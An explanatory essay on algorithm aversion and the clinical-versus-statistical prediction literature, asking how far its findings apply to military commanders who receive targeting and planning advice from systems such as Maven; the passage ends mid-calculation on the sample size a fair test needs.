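# Why Experts Reject Better Algorithms, and Whether the Findings Apply to Military Commanders

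## What it means to reject a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm despite evidence that the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), but it had puzzled psychologists since the 1950s. Simple formulas predicted outcomes such as college grades and parole violations about as well as trained professionals did, or better, yet most of the professionals continued to trust their own judgement. The same problem now arises in war, where software in American headquarters recommends what to strike and with which weapon, and an officer must decide whether to act on the recommendation. Most of what researchers know about such decisions comes from studies of students, physicians, psychologists and business forecasters. It is much less certain how far the findings apply to a commander,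 meaning an officer with the authority to order forces into action and the responsibility for the result.

### Two ways of reaching a prediction

A commuter might have to choose each morning between a taxi and public transport. After ten years on the route, she can decide by looking at the rain and the queue at the taxi rank and remembering how last Friday went. Or she can follow a rule and take public transport unless Google Maps shows that a taxi would be more than 20 minutes faster. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives this rule as an example of an algorithm, though few people would think of it as one.

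When she weighs the evidence in her head, she is using expert judgement. She could not say exactly how much weight she gave the rain, and she might give it more tomorrow. When she follows the rule, she is using mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure combines the evidence and anyone who applies it to the same morning gets the same answer. The older literature uses the terms clinical and statistical (or actuarial) prediction, because the debate began among clinical psychologists.

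An algorithm differs from expert judgment in how it combines the evidence, and it doesn't require a computer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 parole study in which the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors in a prisoner's file were favourable. It also describes a 1941 scale for forecasting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Some of the scale's 30 items were experts' highly interpretive ratings of the patient's character, but the items were combined arithmetically.

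"Algorithm" here covers any fixed procedure that turns data into a prediction or recommendation, from a points score to a large AI model. Grove and Meehl counted a scheme as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the seventy years of evidence about formulas may not apply to it.

### When a refusal counts as aversion

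Strictly, rejecting an algorithm is algorithm aversion only if the algorithm is better at the task, the person has evidence that it is, and the person still prefers human judgement. Many authors use the term more loosely. Sunstein and Gaffe found that it has been applied to people who prefer human forecasters when nobody knows whether the human or the algorithm is better, and even to people who prefer human forecasters who are better than the algorithm. They note that this last preference does not look like a mistake.

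Requiring evidence goes beyond their main definition, but there is a practical reason to do so. A physician who rejects a better tool because she has no way of knowing it is better loses accuracy, but someone can give her the information she lacks by showing her the record. If she has studied the record and still refuses, showing it to her again will probably not help.

In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants played an admissions officer and used real business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. One group made 15 practice forecasts, and after each one saw their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast and the student's actual result. They then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students, which paid a dollar for each estimate within five percentiles of the actual result. Those who had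 seen the model do better than they did and still chose their own estimates met the strict definition of rejecting a better algorithm. A control group did no practice and knew only what the experimenters told them about the model, which is much weaker evidence. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have cited this work as a measure of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about what people do after they see an algorithm err.

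Refusals that fall outside the definition may be sound, for instance when the algorithm is not better at the task in hand. Whether it is better depends on what the task is for. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, nor does it measure how well the software recognised objects in images. But an officer whose aims include sparing civilians could not cite that programme as evidence of a better algorithm for that purpose.

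There may also be no evidence that an algorithm is good, even when it is. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries that do not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot say whether their tools make things better or worse. An officer who hesitates to rely on a tool without such an assessment is showing ordinary caution.

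A commander can also refuse a recommendation without preferring human judgement to the algorithm. She may fully believe the software's identification of a building and still not strike, because the strike would be unlawful or her orders forbid it. Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer whose essay Georgia Tech (2026) republished, distinguishes prediction, which AI improves, from the judgement of what to predict and what to do about it. In these terms, the commander accepts the prediction but decides not to act on it.

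The strict test gives anyone who wants to reject an algorithm a ready excuse. No two tasks are identical, so they can always claim, sometimes correctly, that the evidence came from a different task.

### Accepting and rejecting, rightly and wrongly

A decision-support system is software that gives a recommendation, forecast or warning and leaves the decision to a person. A decision against its recommendation is an override. The person can follow or override the advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

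| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Good advice used | The machine's error becomes the person's error |
| **The person rejects it** | Good advice lost | The override prevents an error |

Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, belongs in the top right-hand cell. Suppose that software identifies 90 vehicles out of 100 correctly and an officer working alone gets 75. If she accepts everything the software tells her, she makes ten errors, but she would have made 25 on her own, so the ten errors alone don't show bias. They would if some of them carried signs that she could have noticed and she had stopped looking. Similarly, in the bottom left-hand cell, rejecting good advice once is little evidence of aversion, but doing so habitually while knowing the machine's record is strong evidence.

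Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, divide automation bias into errors of commission, where the user acts on incorrect guidance, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no alert came. Omission fits into the table only if silence is treated as advice that nothing is wrong. They also warn against treating bias and aversion as two ends of one scale. Someone with a strong automation bias cannot also be averse to the system, but someone without the bias need not be averse either, because her trust may match the system's accuracy.

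Real events are harder to sort into the cells than the table suggests. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Lindsay mentions the case while arguing that worries about automation bias are old. Kahn and colleagues put it in the opposite cell. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The remedy under the first reading would be to teach crews to doubt the system more, and under the second to doubt it less.

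### Measuring how far advice moves people

Acceptance is often partial. For numerical estimates psychologists therefore ask for a first estimate, show the person some advice, ask again, and calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of the experiments by Logg and her co-authors, includes one of their questions, on the probability that a country would face sanctions over cyber attacks. Suppose an analyst's first estimate is 60%. The advice is 30%, and she settles on 54%. She has moved 6 points out of a possible 30:

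(54 − 60) / (30 − 60) = −6 / −30 = 0.2

A score of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a score of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also does not work for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fire, so for those researchers count how often people switch their answer.

Whether a weight of 0.2 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. If neither party is biased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is s² / (s² + a²), where s and a are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the adviser's errors. The best weight is 0.5 if the two are equally good judges, 0.8 if the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the person's, and 0.2 only if they are typically twice as large.

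Giving an algorithm's advice little weight does not show a dislike of algorithms either, because people tend to discount advice from anyone. To separate the two, Logg and colleagues gave all participants the same advice, but told half that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a person. If the first group gives the advice more weight, that is what the researchers call algorithm appreciation. They found it repeatedly, though it was weaker among professional forecasters and when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. This design measures the effect of the label, not whether people would still refuse an algorithm after seeing its record, so findings of appreciation and of aversion can both be correct.

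Three lines of research supply most of the evidence. Since Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, psychologists have compared the accuracy of formulas and professionals on the same predictive tasks. Since 2015, experimenters have offered people a choice between an algorithm and a human judge, and varied what participants knew about each. Other researchers have followed physicians, who work with real patients and receive warnings and recommendations from software throughout the day. Few experiments have studied soldiers; one of them, by Kahn and her co-authors, tested West Point cadets.

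### How commanders meet such advice now

The best-known military decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. It is named after Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how its use spread. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, a corps team of 20 was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026.

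Kahn and her co-authors describe the performance of the team of 20 as comparable to that of the 2,000-person cell in 2003. That is a large saving in labour, but it does not show that the system picks targets more accurately than people do.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Maven software merged intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning. Maven can then compare the available aircraft and weapons and present a commander with options, as a Pentagon demonstration described in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) showed. Once a human approves, Maven can send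 the target data and fire orders to artillery units. So an officer who approves a strike may be accepting several pieces of advice at once: that the system has identified the target correctly, that the target matters more than others, and that this weapon suits it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command responsible for the region, promised that humans would always make the final decision. The pace averages roughly 340 targets a day, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what reaches them. An approval given in those conditions counts as acceptance in the table, but it may involve very little judgement.

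On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These failures differ, because over-reliance means that someone could have caught the error and did not, whereas outdated data may have produced a recommendation that looked sound to everyone who saw it. In late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and both it and Palantir had declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance in the war. Officers may have seen figures that the public has not, but outsiders cannot check whether Maven is a better algorithm, as the strict test requires.

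Advice on operations, unlike the advice on targets discussed so far, deals with how to move and supply forces and in what order to use them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could speed up both the resupply of ammunition to artillery units and the 72-hour cycle in which planners match a day's targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. They acknowledge that the systems they propose do not yet exist.

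Strategy is even further off, because there the commander needs to know whether a campaign of strikes will make the enemy stop. Feldstein complains that targeting systems do not address that question at all, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. According to press reports, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. A commander can trust Maven's list of launch sites and distrust a forecast that destroying them will end the war without contradiction, because a good record on launch sites is no evidence for the forecast.

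## Why formulas combine evidence better than experts

By 1954, when Paul Meehl published his book, about 20 studies had compared professionals with formulas on the same cases. The predictions concerned matters such as parole, college grades and recovery from mental illness, so researchers could check later who had been right. Grove and Meehl report that the formula did as well as the professionals or better in every study. (Meehl had at first credited one of them to the professionals, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.)

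The oldest comparison was Burgess's parole study of 1928. Burgess predicted how each of 3,000 prisoners would do on parole by counting the factors in their favour, and three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

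In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' grades. The equation used two numbers, a student's aptitude score and high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, the results of several more tests and an eight-page form covering topics such as hobbies and siblings, and they interviewed each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

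### Collecting evidence and combining it

Meehl was asking how to combine evidence of any kind, but many professionals took such results to mean that test scores are better evidence than interviews and case histories. Either kind of evidence can be combined by judgment or by formula. For example, a psychologist can form an impression of a patient from test scores, and a clerk can record a nurse's note that the patient is "withdrawn" as a 1 and enter it in a formula.

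The 1941 electroshock scale relied partly on psychiatrists' own impressions, yet it correctly predicted how roughly 81% of 343 patients would do, a figure that comes from adding up the results Grove and Meehl give for each outcome. The psychiatric staff's own forecasts were correct for 45%. The staff's figure is probably too high, because their forecasts may have influenced the later assessment of how the patients had done. The psychiatrists had noticed things that predicted recovery, but they did not combine them well.

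*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they had lived. A formula that used the features the doctors had coded did predict survival time. The formula still depended on the doctors, because only they could read the biopsies. Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at integrating it. Similarly, an intelligence analyst might be indispensable for recognising a launcher in a photograph but do worse than a formula at combining the photograph with six other reports.

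### What the later reviews found

Grove and Meehl summarise an analysis of 136 studies that compared formulas with professionals, on subjects from cancer recovery to business failures and football games. A study counted as a win for one side only if the typical gap in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, professionals won 8, and 64 were ties. The full analysis, which Grove published with four colleagues in 2000, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

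Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight cases in which professionals beat the formulas would reveal a field where experts do better. They found nothing that the cases had in common, and attributed them to chance and to the extra information the professionals often had.

They also argue that ties should count for the formula, because it usually costs less. Lower cost is a sensible reason for a hospital to choose the formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. In 72 of the 136 studies, professionals who ignored the formula would have lost little or no accuracy. The case for formulas is that they rarely do worse and often do better, which should matter to anyone who must choose a method before knowing which kind of case lies ahead.

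A separate review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), reached a similar result for mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies from 56 years of research, statistical methods had a modest overall advantage. In the most rigorous group of studies, they were 13% more accurate.

The advantage can be larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants, employees and students. It measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and results, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

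| What was predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

By one estimate, when a firm that hires three applicants in ten lets experts combine the evidence instead of using a formula, it loses about a quarter of the benefit its tests and interviews could have brought. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases they had more information than the formula used.

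Weights that fit one group of applicants usually fit the next group less well, and when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. The near-tie in the table's last row, however, is largely due to a single study of 38 students in which faculty ratings beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54. Without that study, the experts' average for that row would drop to about 0.38.

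Grove and Meehl found that experience made little or no difference to how well professionals did compared with formulas, and that years of professional schooling made no difference.

Extra information gave the experts no advantage either. In most of the 136 studies, they had all the information the formula used and more, and in no study did the formula have more than they did. Interviews are the most common kind of extra information, and they can make predictions worse. In one sample of 3,246 people in the review by Kuncel and colleagues, ability tests alone had a correlation of 0.50 with academic achievement, while the judgments of interviewers who could see the test scores had a correlation of 0.41. Interviews can still be useful, since several of the successful formulas in the same review include interview ratings, but problems arise when the interviewer also decides how much the interview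 should count.

### Where the accuracy goes

Suppose a selection officer scores two candidates out of ten on a test and an interview. Candidate A gets 8 on the test and 5 in the interview, and candidate B gets 5 and 8. On Monday the officer counts the test double, so A leads by 21 points to 18. On Friday she has just interviewed someone charming and counts the interview double, so B leads by 21 to 18. The candidates' scores haven't changed, so she must have used the wrong weighting on at least one of the two days.

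This inconsistency is a different problem from having the wrong weights. An officer who always counted the interview double would be consistent, but her weights would be wrong if the test was the better guide. Vivid evidence can cause both problems. She gives interviews too much weight in general if a striking manner always impresses her, and her weights shift from one candidate to the next if it impresses her only occasionally. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may pay too much attention to a candidate's personality or demeanour, though they present this as something for researchers to test.

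Psychologists separate these sources of error with the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. They take a set of cases in which they know the evidence, the judge's predictions and the real outcomes, and fit two formulas. One formula uses the evidence to predict the outcomes, which shows how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. The other uses the same evidence to predict what the judge will say, which shows how much weight she gives each piece on average. If the judge's predictions contain nothing useful beyond those average weights, then

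accuracy = match of weights × predictability of the outcome × consistency of the judge

Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. The match is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. Predictability is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcomes, so it is lower when luck affects the outcomes more. Consistency is the correlation between the judge's predictions and those of the formula that models her judgement.

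Take a judge whose weights are nearly right, with a match of 0.9, and set both predictability and consistency at 0.7:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44

If she applied the same weights in the same way every time, her consistency would be 1 and her accuracy would rise by almost half:

0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63

Perfect weights would then bring her to 0.70, the highest accuracy a formula of this kind can reach with this evidence. So inconsistency lowers her accuracy by 0.19, and her imperfect weights lower it by only 0.07. She could know her subject very well and still be less accurate than a formula, and she might never notice, because each of her judgements could look reasonable on its own.

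*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected such figures for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The average match was 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and they would have reached 0.64 if they had applied their own weights with perfect consistency. The average match was 0.88 with two or three cues, or pieces of evidence, and 0.71 with more than three, while consistency did not depend on the number of cues. The lower match with more cues helps to explain why the counsellors got so little from their eight-page forms.

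The full equation has one more term, for anything the judge gets right that fixed weights on the known evidence cannot capture, including valid hunches. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the correlation on which this term depends averaged only 0.05, which adds about 0.02 to accuracy when the equation's other quantities are at their averages. But the correlation was 0.13 in tasks where the judges had to find or work out the evidence for themselves, probably because they were using information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. So some experts who gather their own evidence know something that the formula leaves out, though usually not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

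If inconsistency makes experts much less accurate, a formula that copies an expert should beat the expert. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using the results of a personality test. For each clinician, he built a formula that predicted the clinician's own ratings, without using the correct diagnoses. He then checked both the formula and the clinician against those diagnoses. Grove and Meehl report that the formula beat the clinician it imitated in all 29 cases, while Dawes reports 26. The gain was small, but 15 studies of other tasks have found the same result.

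Bankers seemed to be an exception. Forty-three loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of the time, against 72% for the formulas that copied their judgments. Goldberg pointed out that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled those ratios and rebuilt the formulas, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they copied.

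### Why equal weights do so well

The formulas in these studies did not need carefully chosen weights. Dawes examined 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated some years after admission. He predicted the ratings from three facts in each student's application: a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. When he estimated the best weights statistically and tested the formula on new cases, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the faculty's ratings. The correlation was 0.48 when he instead put the three facts on a common scale and added them up. The admissions committee's judgements correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings, although he could make that comparison for just 23 students.

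Even a correlation of 0.48 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so a formula can be much more accurate than a committee and still be wrong about many people.

Equal weights work because accuracy depends surprisingly little on getting the weights exactly right. Suppose the best formula for predicting success in a course gives a test twice the weight of an interview rating, and that the two are on the same scale and unrelated to each other. The correlation between the scores from that formula and the scores from one with equal weights is

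(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√(2² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 3 / √10 = 0.95

If the best formula's predictions correlate 0.50 with success, the equal-weight formula's predictions correlate 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.47. Doubling or halving a weight lowers the correlation by about 0.03. The drop is smaller if people who do well on the test also tend to do well in the interview.

Estimated weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to estimate them. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases for every cue before trusting them over equal weights. An equal-weight formula uses the data only to put the cues on a common scale, so chance patterns affect it little. Someone still has to know which cues matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and experts are good at that.

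One of his examples is a study of 42 couples in which one partner recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. The formula was very crude: it subtracted the second number from the first. Of the 30 happy couples, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

The common scale matters, however. Grove and Meehl note that adding raw scores does not seem to work as well as weighting them properly. If a test is scored from 200 to 800 and college grades run from 0 to 4, the grades have almost no influence on the total.

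Dawes also shows how to build a formula when nobody has measured the outcome. An admissions office cannot wait 20 years to learn which students had fulfilling careers, but it can choose sensible predictors and add them up. A military headquarters with few reliable records of past results could do the same. Its formula would resemble many successful ones, but the headquarters would have no evidence that this one predicts better than its officers.

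### The objections and how well they hold up

Grove and Meehl list and answer 17 objections they had heard from professionals. One is that the comparisons were unfair. Most of the unfairness favored the professionals, who usually had more information. The analysis also left out studies that let the professionals skip hard cases while the formula had to predict every one. Many of the researchers, including Meehl in a later study, had hoped to show that clinicians could do better. The complaint is stronger where researchers built and tested a formula on the same cases, because that makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, which reduced the formula's lead.

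Another objection is that the studies used weak experts. Professionals who learned from their mistakes might overtake the formula, and a particular professional might already be better than most. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on 861 cases in a row, and they still did not come close to a formula that gave four test scores equal weight. Feedback can bring weaker judges closer to the better ones, but Grove and Meehl found no sign that it takes the better ones past the formula. A statistician can also usually add what a judge learns to the formula, which will then apply it every time.

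A professional who believes she is an exception may be right. But if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, she needs a record of her predictions to show that she is one of them, and few professionals keep one. If she had beaten the formula on enough recorded cases, that would be good evidence that the literature's general finding does not apply to her.

Odds are the best guide to a single case unless you know how that case will turn out. Professionals also object that averages are no guide to the individual in front of them, and Grove and Meehl reply with a hypothetical in which a dictator forces you to fire one of two revolvers at your own head. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. You will fire only once, so there is no average, but anyone would still care which revolver they used.

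This answers the objection as professionals usually put it, but Grove and Meehl admit that a difficulty remains. Every case belongs to many groups, each with its own odds. Meehl's chance of dying within the year was one figure based on white men of 75, a higher figure based on those with his heart-valve damage, and lower than that based on those who also walked five miles a day. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, most of which would contain too few people to give reliable odds. Statistics alone cannot settle which group to use, so somebody has to judge. Some facts are also decisive but too rare for any formula to include, and Meehl accepted that these can justify overriding the formula.

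Some professionals say they don't have to choose between judgment and formulas because they use both. Grove and Meehl answer that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant, so when the committee and the formula disagree, the school has to follow one of them. That is true of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open fire. The argument is less convincing for numerical estimates, because a planner can average her figure with the formula's. If their errors are independent, the average can be more accurate than either.

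The strongest objection is that a formula built in one place or period may not work in another. Grove and Meehl reply that experts also learned their trade in another place and time, and that a clinic can test a borrowed formula by having a clerk count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Kuncel and colleagues add that changes in the proper weights do little harm unless a fact that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. Job applicants rarely try to cause such a reversal, but an enemy who learns that radio traffic marks a building as a headquarters can put the transmitters in an empty one.

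## When the formula's advantage holds, and whether command meets the conditions

The parole boards and colleges in Meehl's studies did not face an enemy who was trying to fool them. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains other ways in which their decisions suited a formula. Each question had only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The evidence was machine-readable, or a clinician could make it so. The researchers scored each method by its average success over many cases. Meehl thought that open-ended questions still needed an expert.

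### Why scoring by averages favours a rule

Suppose that 100 aircraft approach a warship over several months, and that all of them have the same speed, height and heading in the ship's records. Eighty are civilian and 20 are military. A rule that calls them all civilian is right 80 times. A crew that calls 80 of them civilian and 20 military, with only those records to go on, can expect to be right 68 times:

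(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) × 100 = 68

The crew got the proportions exactly right but still did worse than a rule that always gives the same answer. To beat the rule, the crew would need information that isn't in the records.

The same thing happens with probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which here is 1 for a military aircraft and 0 for a civilian one. Lower scores are better. Giving every aircraft a 20% chance of being military produces an average score of 0.16. An officer who gives half of them 0% and the other half 40%, on no better evidence, can expect to average 0.20.

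Recht proves the general case by grouping people whose data are identical. The best prediction for each group depends only on how often the event happened in that group and on the scoring method. The choice of scoring method therefore determines which procedure is best. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". If mistaking a military aircraft for a civilian one counted five times as heavily as the opposite mistake, the best rule for these 100 aircraft would be to call them all military.

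Recht goes a little too far in concluding that statistical rules are almost by definition more accurate than intuition. The best rule in hindsight uses rates that nobody knew beforehand, whereas a real formula has to estimate them from past cases. Recht also warns that medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. His proof assumes that any two people with the same data are given the same prediction, which rules out an expert who notices something not in the data. In most of the studies, the experts had extra information and still did not beat the formula, but that is an empirical result that no theorem guarantees.

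### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they agreed on most things.

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to draw up a list of options. The researchers expected each commander to compare two options, but most thought of only one. A commander would use more than a decade of experience to recognise the kind of fire, then think of a plausible response and imagine carrying it out in that building. If she saw a flaw, she changed the plan, and if she couldn't fix it, she considered the next most plausible response. Researchers have since found the same method in military command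 and control.

Intuition of this kind is a form of recognition. It develops only where cues are reliable and people have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether she read them correctly. Long-term political forecasting has neither reliable cues nor quick feedback. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts for years, found that they predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

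Feedback can also be quick and wrong. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he spread the infection and his hunches came true. An officer who recorded everyone killed in a strike as a fighter would likewise appear never to make a mistake.

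Klein's findings do not show that a fire commander would beat a formula. Researchers in his tradition usually rely on peers to identify experts, so they compare good commanders with worse ones. A clinician can be much better than a novice and still do worse than a formula.

Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do much better than people when the cues are weak, because people struggle to find weak cues and use them consistently. They expect the same when the cues are so strong that almost every answer is easy, because people then err only when their attention lapses. An experienced officer should therefore have the best chance of matching an algorithm between these extremes, where the cues are good but take years to learn.

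Expertise seems to develop more in some military jobs than in others. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as activities in which good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. But a poker player can play thousands of hands in a year and sees the result of each within minutes. War may be regular enough to make intuition possible but give commanders too little practice to develop it.

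### Prediction and judgement

Someone has to choose Recht's scoring method by deciding, for example, that one mistake is five times as bad as another. This is roughly what Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) mean by judgement in *Prediction and Judgment*. They argue that as AI makes prediction cheaper, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. Both may be lacking in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people.

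The distinction comes from economics. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, define judgement as working out the payoffs in a choice between a risky action and a safe one. Suppose that a convoy can take a short road that may have mines on it or a long road that is certainly clear. Software puts the chance of hitting a mine on the short road at 10%. The short road is the better choice if

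0.9 × value of the time saved > 0.1 × cost of hitting a mine

The convoy should risk hitting a mine if that would be less than nine times as bad as the delay. The record of past convoys doesn't show whether it would be, because that depends on who is in the trucks and who is waiting for them.

Prediction and judgement are harder to separate in a headquarters, because a ranked list of targets already reflects somebody's view of what matters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that a system might learn to rank easily confirmed targets above more valuable ones. The officer who receives the list would then be applying her judgement to options that the system had ranked for the wrong goal.

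Judgement can be as inconsistent as prediction. A commander who accepts a certain risk to civilians one day and refuses the same risk the next could write down her limits and use software to check each plan against them. Officers also sometimes call something a judgement when part of it is a prediction. For example, "These strikes are justified because they will make the enemy negotiate" includes a forecast that may be wrong.

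### Five tasks of command

Whether a formula could prove itself in command depends on the task.

| Task | Repetition | Feedback | Result of the rejected option | Opponent who adapts | Agreement on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an aircraft | Constant | Often within hours | Often visible | Sometimes | High |
| Forecasting supply needs | Daily | Within days | Mostly visible | Indirectly | High |
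| Choosing a course of action | Occasional | Weeks, mixed with luck | Hidden | Yes | Partial |
| Judging an enemy's resolve | Rare | Months or years | Hidden | Yes, and conceals it | High in principle, but hard to measure |
| Deciding on war | Very rare | Years, and disputed | Hidden | Yes | Low |

Identifying aircraft comes closest to Meehl's conditions. There are few possible answers, the radar data are already on a computer, and a landing at a civilian airport confirms what the aircraft was. But the percentage of correct answers would be a poor measure of performance. If one aircraft in 10,000 is hostile, a rule that calls them all civilian is right 99.99% of the time and is useless for defence. Peacetime records also contain few real attacks to learn from, and an enemy may imitate an airliner or feed the system false sensor data, a danger that Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list.

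Supply forecasts are easy to check, because each day's use of shells shows how accurate the previous day's forecast was. But a battery that has run out of shells fires none, so its records show low use when its need is greatest. The enemy also affects demand, since a quiet front can become a major battle overnight. For now, the larger problem is getting the data into a machine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of it exists only in individual units' PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets, and they consider this a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

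Choosing a course of action is partly open-ended, because somebody has to think of the options first. If a commander attacks from the north and wins, nobody learns what an attack from the south would have achieved. A parole board likewise can't learn how the prisoners it keeps in would have behaved, but it can learn from the many it releases. The enemy makes matters worse, because he will prepare for a plan that has worked three times. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a system trained to follow existing doctrine may do poorly against irregular tactics. Specifying the goal is less of a problem at this level, because a commander can tell her staff how many losses she will accept to take a bridge by Thursday.

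Evidence about an enemy's resolve is suspect because a government close to giving in has good reason to look determined, and its leaders may not know themselves how much more they will endure. The wording of the question also affects how easily the answer can be checked. Anyone can check whether a government accepted a ceasefire by 30 June, but it is much harder to check whether bombing weakened its will, because nobody can observe the same government in the same month without the bombing.

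Software may soon contribute more directly to decisions to go to war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) calls this "imminent and inevitable", and reports that contractors have already tested systems that try to anticipate an adversary's attacks. Predicting whether a neighbour will attack is only part of deciding whether to fight, which also depends on what a country's people think is worth dying for. People often disagree about that, and a formula can't minimise errors when they don't agree on what counts as an error.

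### How many decisions a fair test needs

Even when a task does repeat, it takes many cases to show that software does it better. Suppose that software is right 70% of the time and officers are right 60% of the time. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a risk of only 5% of finding a difference when there is none. Standard statistical tables turn those two requirements into the figures 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of decisions needed from each side is about

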